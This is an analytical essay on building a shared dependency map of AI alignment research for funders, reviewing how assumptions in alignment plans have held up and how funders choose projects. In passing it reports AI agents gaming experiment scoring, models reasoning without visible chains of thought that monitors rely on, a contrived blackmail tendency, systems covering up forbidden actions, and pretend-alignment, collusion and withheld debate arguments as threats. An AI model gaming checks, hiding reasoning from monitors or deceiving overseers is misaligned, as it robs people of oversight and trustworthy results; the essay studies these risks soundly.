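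#### The objection that the proofs were trivial

One reader examined the Lean code for debate and found little of substance. The formal version covered a simple game in which the judge could quickly work out the answer without any debaters. A result about how one mistaken judgement leads to a false verdict considered only a single example, in which both the judgement and the verdict were wrong. Another theorem was a trivial statement about whole numbers with debate-related variable names.

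Zarncke accepted most of this. He said he had taken the main result about debate from the 2018 paper without deriving it, that the example should not have been described as a general theorem, and that the other theorem's name was misleading. He maintained that the example was enough to refute the idea that debate guarantees truth even when the judge is wrong. He also said the assumptions were hypotheses for others to check.

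The reader's objection leaves the informal map largely intact, because separating two problems can be helpful without a proof. But the objection does show that machine-checked code adds little confidence when the hard questions are in the definitions. The reader agreed that precise propositions equivalent to real alignment problems would be important, but doubted that Zarncke's method was producing them.

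#### The route that disappeared

The first version of the graph seemed to offer an alternative route that bypassed five other problems. The route went through coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Few research agendas addressed it, so a funder might have seen it as a neglected and valuable opportunity.

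Zarncke suggested at the time that the problem might instead be unsolvable, and noted that it appeared in the graph as a black box with no inputs. After feedback from readers, he revised the graph on 22 August 2026 and no longer considered it a separate route. This removed an "or" point, in the terms of the earlier models. A funder who had supported this work as insurance against failure elsewhere would have had less protection than the first graph suggested.

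Zarncke also qualified the remaining arrows. He suggested that progress on some problems might unblock others, but added that "Entailment is not tractability". A general theorem entails all its special cases, yet mathematicians often prove the special cases first. The cases of Fermat's last theorem with exponents three and four were proved centuries before the general theorem. A funder who always started with the proposition that entails the most could end up paying for the hardest problem first.

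The empty cells in the table were just as hard to interpret. They could mark neglected problems, problems that no longer mattered, or research that Zarncke had missed because it used different terms. His own work appeared to cover every column, which he attributed to knowing it better than he knew other people's work.

### Inventories without dependencies

Most surveys of the field avoid these difficulties by drawing few or no dependencies between problems. The 2025 Singapore Consensus groups research priorities into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they exist. Because a list like this sets no order, researchers who disagree about which problem comes first can all accept it, but it gives a funder little help in choosing between problems.

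The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety is more like a directory, with a summary, recent papers, funders and a rough number of full-time staff for each research agenda. It lists 17 papers and 10 to 50 people for emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. For work on making openly released models harder to misuse, it lists 5 papers and 10 to 100 people. These ranges are too wide to show which of the two areas has more staff, but such estimates can show where almost nobody works.

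In the simulations by Muldoon and Weisberg, scientists neglected a harder project largely because they could not see what others were doing. A directory can help with that even if people disagree about the dependencies or the dependency map is wrong. It cannot show whether a neglected area matters, which is what the map is for. A funder could use both by taking a subproblem from the debate sketch and looking up who already works on it.

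### Disagreement about the goal

A dependency map needs an end point, and "alignment" can refer to several different ones. Krueger distinguishes systems that share a person's ultimate values from systems that do one task the way the person would want. Christiano uses the word for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes fails. Another possible end point is a system that has different values from ours but poses no serious danger.

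These goals require different work. Researchers building a system that shares people's ultimate values would have to find out what those values are and whose should count. They might not need to for a system that performs one task under strict limits, but the limits would have to hold. The debate sketch has a narrow goal of this sort. It aims for usually correct answers to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements.

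Nguyen and Barnett's complaint was partly about which goal counts. It led Zarncke, who had thought of himself as an alignment researcher for years, to ask whether his work addressed superintelligence or only "more prosaic normal alignment". The same project could look essential for aligning today's systems but irrelevant to aligning superintelligence. A shared map would therefore need to include several goals and record which subproblems serve each.

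Some of these goals may also compete. In a summary of corrigibility, Zarncke notes that nobody knows of a goal that would make a system reliably accept correction while pursuing it. A system with a fixed goal will usually achieve less of that goal if people shut the system down or change it, so it has a reason to resist. Making a system better at acting on its values could then make it harder to correct. Dependency maps normally show when one result requires another, but not when one undermines another. If a map groups value learning and corrigibility under "alignment", success in each looks like progress even if the two cannot coexist.

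Some versions of alignment may also be impossible, as Zarncke suspected of extrapolated volition. Narrow impossibility results can help. For example, the limit that Li and colleagues proved for debate rules out a whole class of approaches and identifies the assumption that researchers would have to drop.

A proof that nobody could align an arbitrarily capable system would have much larger consequences. It would close every route on a map whose only end point was aligning such a system. Much of the debate sketch would still apply, because it concerns a slightly superhuman system with limited powers and allows for some errors. Funders would have good reason to move money towards similarly limited goals, and towards ways of preventing anyone from building more capable systems than those goals cover.

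Researchers may never get such a proof, and may fail to find a method in time. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from developers wrongly believing they have succeeded. Developers who know they have failed can still decide not to deploy the system. A map could support that decision by listing the evidence that would show each route had failed.

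## How the assumptions behind alignment plans have held up

The chip roadmaps gave figures for specific years, so anyone can work out how wrong they were. Alignment plans rarely do this. Most name a method and give reasons for expecting it to work, and readers can check those reasons against later evidence.

The five assumptions below were hand-picked, so the share that failed is not evidence about alignment plans in general. Teams that changed course in public are also overrepresented, because a team that quietly drops a plan seldom explains what went wrong.

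| Statement | Assumption |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The company would give its alignment team the computing power it had promised |
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI systems could do most alignment research, and people could trust the results |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sparse autoencoders would reveal the concepts that a model uses |
| Arb Research, 2025 | A model's written reasoning shows what it is thinking |
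| OpenAI, 2023 | Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations |

### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

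Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from three weeks later, gives intermediate dates:

| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know which techniques could align an automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work is engineering |
| Mid-2026 | Have the automated researcher mostly finished |
| Mid-2027 | Know how to align superintelligence |

Leike made these dates conditional on the pace of AI progress. If models weren't good enough to help with research by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan. Few of the chip roadmap's dates had such conditions.

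OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, for a reason that the schedule did not cover. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

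According to one of these people, nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The team published some research, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Nobody can say whether the team would have met its target with the full amount.

OpenAI's leaders then emphasized testing models under development over theories about how to make future models safe. The following year, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The deadline is still some months away.

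A dependency map from 2023 would have included most of the technical problems, because OpenAI's announcement listed them. It would probably have left out the computing power, since maps of research problems rarely show who has agreed to fund the work. The plan for 450-millimetre wafers had the same weakness because it relied on a few companies that were free to leave. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, so a clear definition of the promised 20 percent of computing power would have exposed the shortfall within months.

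### AI systems as alignment researchers

The idea of an automated researcher lasted longer than the team. Leike wanted AI systems to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. If people still do a share r of the work, their output can grow by a factor of at most 1/r, which is 100 at 99 percent automation and 1,000 at 99.9 percent.

Filan put a common objection to Leike. A system that could do this work would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, so it might already be dangerous. Aligning it could then be most of the original problem. Leike replied that people could give the system small, self-contained tasks and combine the results, so it would not need long-term goals.

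By 2025 Leike was leading a team at Anthropic, and the company has since tested part of the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a simple model of scalable oversight, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a system that knows more than they do. The score is

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

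A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods, then nine Claude agents worked on the problem for another five days at a cost of about $18,000.

| Test | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.23 |
| Best result from the agents | 0.97 |
| Agents' best method, on mathematics | 0.94 |
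| Agents' best method, on programming | 0.47 |
| Agents' best method, on a full-scale Claude model | No significant improvement |

The full-scale trial tested only one method and used simple scoring, so Anthropic thinks the disappointing result may not reflect a basic limit. But Anthropic also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they had.

The experiment also weakens Leike's answer to Filan. The agents did much worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps than when the agents chose their own. Breaking research into small tasks may therefore reduce performance more than Leike expected, though this does not mean that the agents had long-term goals. Some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those results.

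A second experiment, in August 2026, went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85 percent on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so this comparison overstates the agents' advantage.

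Anthropic also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an unfinished version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap in 60 hours, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic's own training achieved in the released model.

The assumption that AI systems could do useful alignment research has therefore held for problems where progress can be scored reliably. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because public tests already measure them, and contrast them with problems such as scalable oversight, where progress is hard to judge. According to Anthropic's full report on the first experiment, the main bottleneck is shifting from ideas to the design of evaluations.

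A 2023 roadmap would have identified the problem of whether the automated researcher could be trusted, since most of OpenAI's plan was about how to align and check it. In the same interview, Leike was less worried that systems would be misaligned than that nobody would know how aligned they were.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to read concepts from these numbers, but a model usually spreads one concept across many of them, and each number helps represent many concepts.

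A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each f is the strength of that pattern. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would correspond to a concept that people could recognise. In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had two main goals, to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

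Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a model, so the team could not check the features directly. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested them indirectly. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks, they should already beat simpler methods at some practical task.

They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones, from the activations of one of Google's small Gemma models. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different disguises. The alternative method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation, without identifying concepts.

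The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they had only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

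Results on one task would not have changed the team's plans on their own, but other groups had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. By December 2025 the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a problem and measures progress on it.

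Sparse autoencoders have not fulfilled the hope that they would make models easy to understand in general, but they still have uses. They helped Smith and colleagues find accidental formatting differences between their datasets, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a "valuable tool".

A 2024 map of research topics would have made work on autoencoders look healthy because so many people were doing it. A map of results would have had to include the claim that the features match concepts the model really uses, and would have shown little evidence for it. It could also have listed the comparison with a linear probe as an easy test to run before building larger autoencoders. The team changed course about a year after stating its goals, much faster than the chip industry revised the clock speeds in its roadmap.

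### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second AI system can read this text for signs that the model is about to misbehave. Arb Research's 2025 review estimated that more than 500 people were working on aligning models by training them further. It listed the assumptions this approach requires, ending with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent."

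Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model cannot do a difficult task without it. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that this dependence and other conditions that oversight relies on would probably weaken unless somebody intervened. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

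In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take more than about 6 minutes. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra has less need to reason where people can see, but not that it hides misbehaviour.

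*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same trend in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining models to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitors that examine activations directly. Linear probes may be good enough for some of this work, so the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders don't rule it out.

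The loss of visible reasoning would also make cheating harder to detect in automated research. In Anthropic's August experiment, an AI monitor read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tended to appear in its reasoning. It warned that this might not be true of future models.

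Planners could easily have flagged this assumption, since Arb Research had already listed it in 2025. But the list gave no way to tell when the assumption was failing. UK AISI provided one by running the same kinds of test on successive models. A map could record such a test beside the assumption, along with the projects that would be at risk if the results got worse.

### Whether alignment training carries over

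Developers can train a model on only a small part of the situations it will face in use, so they rely on good behaviour generalising to the rest. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement of the Superalignment team, OpenAI listed "favorable generalization properties" among the assumptions that could break down, and the team made generalisation one of its research topics.

Recent evidence is mixed. The best methods from Anthropic's August experiment also worked on tests that the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

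Unwanted traits can spread further than developers intend. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied training a model to imitate another model's answers after removing the bad examples, and found that this filtering worked surprisingly poorly.

Engels and Nanda studied three traits of a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to attempt blackmail in a highly contrived test. For each of these two traits, they found a small set of prompts that they could drop from the training data without removing the trait. Having a different model write the answers to those prompts did remove it. The traits apparently came from the model that wrote the original answers, but Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carried them.

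These results concern two separate claims about generalisation. One is that good behaviour spreads far enough, and the other is that bad behaviour doesn't spread from data that looks harmless. A map could easily show them as a single problem, even though progress on one may not help much with the other. OpenAI's footnote shows that a 2023 map could have included the general assumption, though probably not this distinction.

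### Assumptions that held

OpenAI's 2023 plan assumed that researchers could study many problems of superintelligence alignment on existing models. The experiments above all used existing models, and several changed what research teams did next. Critics could reasonably have doubted the assumption, since the systems that worried OpenAI did not exist, and the experiments cannot show that their lessons will apply to much more capable systems.

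Training on feedback has also produced better-behaved models than a pessimist might have predicted. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which makes some of these models. Lindsey has since described notable cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The assumption has held for most everyday use, but that is a lower standard than safety in every case.

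UK AISI's warning about oversight was also correct, and if anything too mild. Forecasts that a safeguard will weaken as models improve may be easier to get right than forecasts that a new method will work.

### When different techniques fail together

Many AI developers now hope to combine several imperfect safeguards instead of finding one perfect method. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show why the success of this approach depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each with a 0.1 chance of failure, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all the safeguards always fail together.

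Safeguards that share only some of their causes of failure can be almost as risky as safeguards that share all of them. If each of ten safeguards has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and half of that chance comes from a single cause that defeats all ten, the chance of disaster is at least one in twenty. The same is true of parallel research projects that share an assumption.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that could make an alignment technique fail:

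- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

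They then judged which conditions threaten each of seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
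| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI helpers, and a model learns from the results | 2 to 4 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The range for iterated amplification reflects an inconsistency in the paper. According to its table, the technique avoids deception and collusion, but according to its text, both remain possible.

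The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training share five failure conditions, so using all three gives much less protection than it appears. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. They also argue that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as other techniques.

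These counts are two researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and they give every condition equal weight. A technique with one very likely failure could be worse than one with five unlikely failures. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned system, and those measures may have different weaknesses.

Dung and Mai find that six of the seven techniques depend on how models generalise from alignment training. A map that showed these six as separate routes to a safe system would make the field look better protected than it is. If it showed the shared assumption as its own point, with an arrow to each technique, a funder could see how to reduce the common risk, either by studying generalisation or by supporting an approach that avoids the assumption, such as Scientist AI. Dung and Mai expect Scientist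 AI to perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies little reason to adopt it. They therefore suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop it.

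## How a shared map could guide alignment funding

### How funders choose projects now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

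Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It marked eight topics as favourites and three as topics that would be held to a higher standard, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy warned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and it expected to fund some projects outside the list. It grouped the areas by theme and mentioned a dependency only in passing, noting that some ways of making models transparent may have to wait for better interpretability methods.

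MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a research placement with the funder's technical team and gives some idea of how staff prepare such calls. They review the literature, consult outside experts, and assess possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are criteria for judging one project at a time.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving also put more effort into finding people to start new organisations. It gave $160 million to one of these, Resolution, which will pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment at once. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

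The British government runs a more conventional competition, the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million and received more than 800 applications. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. UK AISI derives many of the problems it wants to fund from safety cases, so dependencies influenced its choice of problems. They were not among the published criteria for choosing between applications.

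Dependencies played a larger part in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned to build mathematical tools for proving that a system is safe, and to pay a non-profit £18 million to develop AI that could use them. ARIA says it had already funded teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million.

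In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded the programme director's expectations, so AI companies would probably supply the missing capabilities anyway. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to the tools and drops the hope of an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematical safety checks.

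ARIA was right that the tools would need capable AI, but it wrongly expected to have to pay for that AI itself. A dependency map should therefore record which results are likely to arrive without a funder's help.

### What expert surveys measure

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 105 areas of AI safety and security research for funders. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded. Each respondent rated about five areas from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area out of 25.

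Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have been 19.83 and the area would have come third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Many of the people invited had written papers on the areas being rated, and because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

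A larger survey of the same kind would still miss dependencies. Suppose two results would prevent a disaster together, but neither would help alone. An expert who takes the first question literally should rate both as unimportant, while one who expects the other result to arrive anyway should rate both highly. Their ratings would average to a middling score, and a funder who saw only that score would not learn that the experts disagreed about a dependency.

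Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a project with RAND, consulted more than 20 experts and ranked areas of AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective were shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. Tools like these can help many projects at once, so a funder who could see which projects needed them could better judge their value.

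### How alignment differs from chipmaking

The conditions that made the chip roadmap useful are only partly present in alignment:

| Condition | Chip industry in the 1990s | Alignment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of progress | Feature size and cost | Tests for particular failures, but none for alignment as a whole |
| Common platform | CMOS | Mostly large language models, which change quickly |
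| Customers who pay for success | Buyers of faster, cheaper chips | Buyers of well-behaved products, but few buyers of protection against rare disasters |
| Independent funders | Many chipmakers and suppliers, plus government | One funder provides over half of expected philanthropic grants |
| Secrecy | Companies shared early research and competed on products | Companies keep some of their strongest models private |
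| Pace | Components per chip doubled in about 18 months | The length of tasks AI can do doubles in about 3.6 months |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates 2026 grants for nine philanthropic funders, totaling about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of this, and the three largest funders together for about 90 percent. The figures are rough and count some money twice. The funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is helping to start a smaller fund, Lightcone Commons.

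A handful of funders can coordinate by talking to one another, so they need a public map less than hundreds of chip companies did. A bad map could also do more damage in alignment than in chipmaking. A chipmaker that disagreed with the ITRS could spend its own money differently, but a mistake in a map that Coefficient Giving followed could affect more than half of philanthropic funding.

The lack of paying customers matters most for negative results. A chipmaker that met a target had something to sell. A researcher who shows that an oversight method will fail may have prevented a disaster, but has produced nothing a company wants to buy, so funders would have to pay for such findings deliberately. Resolution has said it will look for evidence that alignment is difficult as well as for solutions, and that it wants to stay independent partly so it can publicise any obstacles.

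Secrecy limits what outsiders can put on a map. Resolution predicts that some frontier models will not be widely available until long after companies develop them. Independent researchers could then be testing assumptions on models weaker than the unreleased ones. Song and colleagues suggest that rival developers could still benefit from sharing some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It would be sensible for a shared map to start with these.

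### How often to revise the map

Full editions of the ITRS came out every two years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how quickly AI is improving in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It uses the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. On its largely software-based tasks, this was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over two years, that gives

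2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

Public models could already complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would take them to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not continue, and task length is only one measure of capability.

The 1994 chip roadmap assumed that complexity would quadruple every three years, or grow about 2.5-fold every two years. AI task length grows that much in less than five months. By this measure, an alignment map would need a new edition roughly every five months to be as up to date as the ITRS was.

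Researchers could retest the map's assumptions about models after every major release and review its dependencies once a year. Rewriting the whole map after every release would be wasteful, because a new model may change whether an argument's claims are true but does not change which claims the argument needs. Spencer and Seidel conceded that even chip roadmaps were out of date as soon as they were written.

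### Safeguards against a mistaken map

Some ways to keep a map from entrenching mistakes have been tried before, and others are inferences from what went wrong with the chip roadmaps.

| Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|
| Assumptions with confidence levels | The MTAIR project worked towards probabilities; tying grants to them is an inference |
| A mark for "no known solution" | The red cells in the ITRS |
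| Decision dates | The ITRS lithography charts |
| Rival maps | An inference, close to Rosenstock and colleagues' advice to have some researchers test unpopular options |
| Money for work off the map | Open Philanthropy allowed such work in 2025; a fixed share is an inference |
| Published scoring of old editions | An inference from later comparisons by Khan and Nickel |

#### Assumptions and confidence levels

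The chip industry's experience suggests that each assumption on an alignment map should be listed with a probability, the names of people who disagree, and an observation that would be reason to reconsider it. The 1994 committee openly assumed that Moore's law would continue, but its tables did not show that many experts doubted it.

ARIA could have used such a trigger, for example by agreeing to reconsider the £18 million if two frontier models in a row beat its forecasts. Its programme director had noticed the trend but did not think of cancelling the competition until a colleague suggested it.

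#### No known solution

A red cell could mark a problem that experts expected to solve late or one they expected never to solve. O'Brien and colleagues' survey has a similar ambiguity. Experts rated "eliciting latent knowledge" (getting a model to reveal what it knows) 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. The lower score could mean that the problem is close to hopeless, or that $10 million over two years is too little.

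O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. If they are right, a funder should make a bigger grant, but if the problem is close to hopeless, the funder should look for a way around it. Mapmakers should therefore ask experts whether they mean that a problem needs a larger programme or that it is close to hopeless.

#### Decision dates

Decision dates have the weakest record, because the lithographers let theirs pass without deciding and were probably better off for it. It was more useful to set a condition that a method must meet, such as a minimum number of wafers per hour.

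Funders already attach conditions to alignment grants. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. These conditions concern the organisation's growth rather than its findings. A funder could also release money when a method clearly passes or fails an agreed test. It would have to pay the same for either result, or researchers would have a reason to hide failures.

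#### Rival maps

A second group could have published a slower forecast alongside the 1994 committee's. Rival maps for alignment would be cheap. The chip roadmap's organisers spent about $1 million a year, and three maps at that price would cost 0.3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The groups would need to start from different methods and be free to disagree. One could begin with debate, another with interpretability, and a third with the view that nobody will align superintelligence in time. Subproblems that all three groups identified would be fairly safe investments. Song and colleagues' list of priorities is less useful for this purpose because they designed it to present points of broad agreement.

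#### Money for work off the map

The chip industry's main search for a new kind of transistor received about $20 million a year, less than a thousandth of what chip companies worldwide had been spending on research and development. By contrast, 5 percent of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 commitments would be $50 million, more than the planned budget of its 2025 call.

EA Funds, which is launching a fund for early-stage AI projects, expects most such grants to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the rest. Reserving money does not guarantee success, since the chip industry's search did not find a successor. The people who spend the money should not also draw the map, because they may favour familiar ideas.

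#### Scoring old editions

Regular scoring might have exposed the chip roadmap's worst forecast early. The 2003 edition implied clock speeds of about 5.3 GHz in 2005, but processors had levelled off at about 3 GHz by then. The committee did not cut its forecast until 2007.

Alignment maps could use the Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts. The penalty for each forecast is

(probability given − outcome)²

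where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Somebody who gives a claim a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Giving every claim 0.5 earns 0.25 each time, so a map with a higher average would be worse than one that expressed no opinion. This works only for claims that somebody can test. A claim like "this method will help with alignment" would never receive a score.

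### A sample entry

The entry below covers one subproblem of the debate safety case, which is to show that a trained debater is not holding back good arguments. The goal, the related claims and the state of the evidence come from Buhl and colleagues. The format, the planted-argument test and the funding rules are inferences with no published source.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to establish | Training has taught the debater to use the best arguments it can find |
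| Goal | Safe, low-stakes use of an AI researcher that learned through debate |
| Also needed for this goal | Debate rules that reward correct answers, a low error rate in use, and limits on the harm from errors |
| Must come first | Nothing, since researchers can assume for now that the debate rules are sound |
| Status | No known solution, but researchers have a first test to try |
| Evidence | Very little, even about how serious the problem is |
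| First assumption | Holding back is the main obstacle to good play. Confidence: low ("mostly a hunch") |
| Second assumption | Further training would bring out the missing arguments. Confidence: low, because the debater could keep holding back |
| Other methods affected | Any that rely on rewards to bring out a model's full ability |
| Related work | Resolution's interest in whether practical training can reach safe forms of debate |
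| Next test | Train some debaters to withhold known arguments, then see whether researchers who don't know which ones can identify them |
| Fund more if | The detection method also works on stronger models |
| Look for another route if | Detection gets worse with each new model |
| Review | After every major model release |

Suppose a grantmaker has one proposal for a large debate experiment and another for this detection test. The entry gives two reasons to fund the test first. If nobody can tell when a debater is holding back, good results from the large experiment will be hard to interpret. A detection method could also help with other kinds of training. The large experiment can be run without the test, so the grantmaker could still fund both at once if time were short.

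The test has a weakness, because an argument that researchers taught a model to hide may be easier to find than one it withholds without being taught to. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call supported a similar approach, in which researchers plant hidden faults in models and check whether standard alignment methods find them. The results could help a mapmaker decide how much to trust the test.

### Objections to a shared map

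Alignment may be too young for a roadmap. Researchers disagree about both the goal and the methods, and they may not yet have the right concepts. Spencer and Seidel found similar doubts in universities, most of which believed that individual researchers and their students were best placed to choose their own directions.

This is a good argument against putting dates on discoveries and against a single map of the whole field. It is less convincing against a map of one safety case, which already sets out what would have to be true. Young fields change their assumptions often, which makes it more useful to write them down. ARIA replaced two central assumptions within about two years of starting its programme, and outsiders can follow its reasoning because it published those assumptions.

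Another objection is that maps favour problems that are easy to describe. Arb Research tries to include early, hard-to-describe work in its annual review but admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, evaluations dominated the top of the ranking and theory clustered at the bottom. They acknowledge that asking about $10 million and two years put long-term research at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy likewise set a higher bar for new ideas about superintelligence. A shared map could push even more money toward legible problems.

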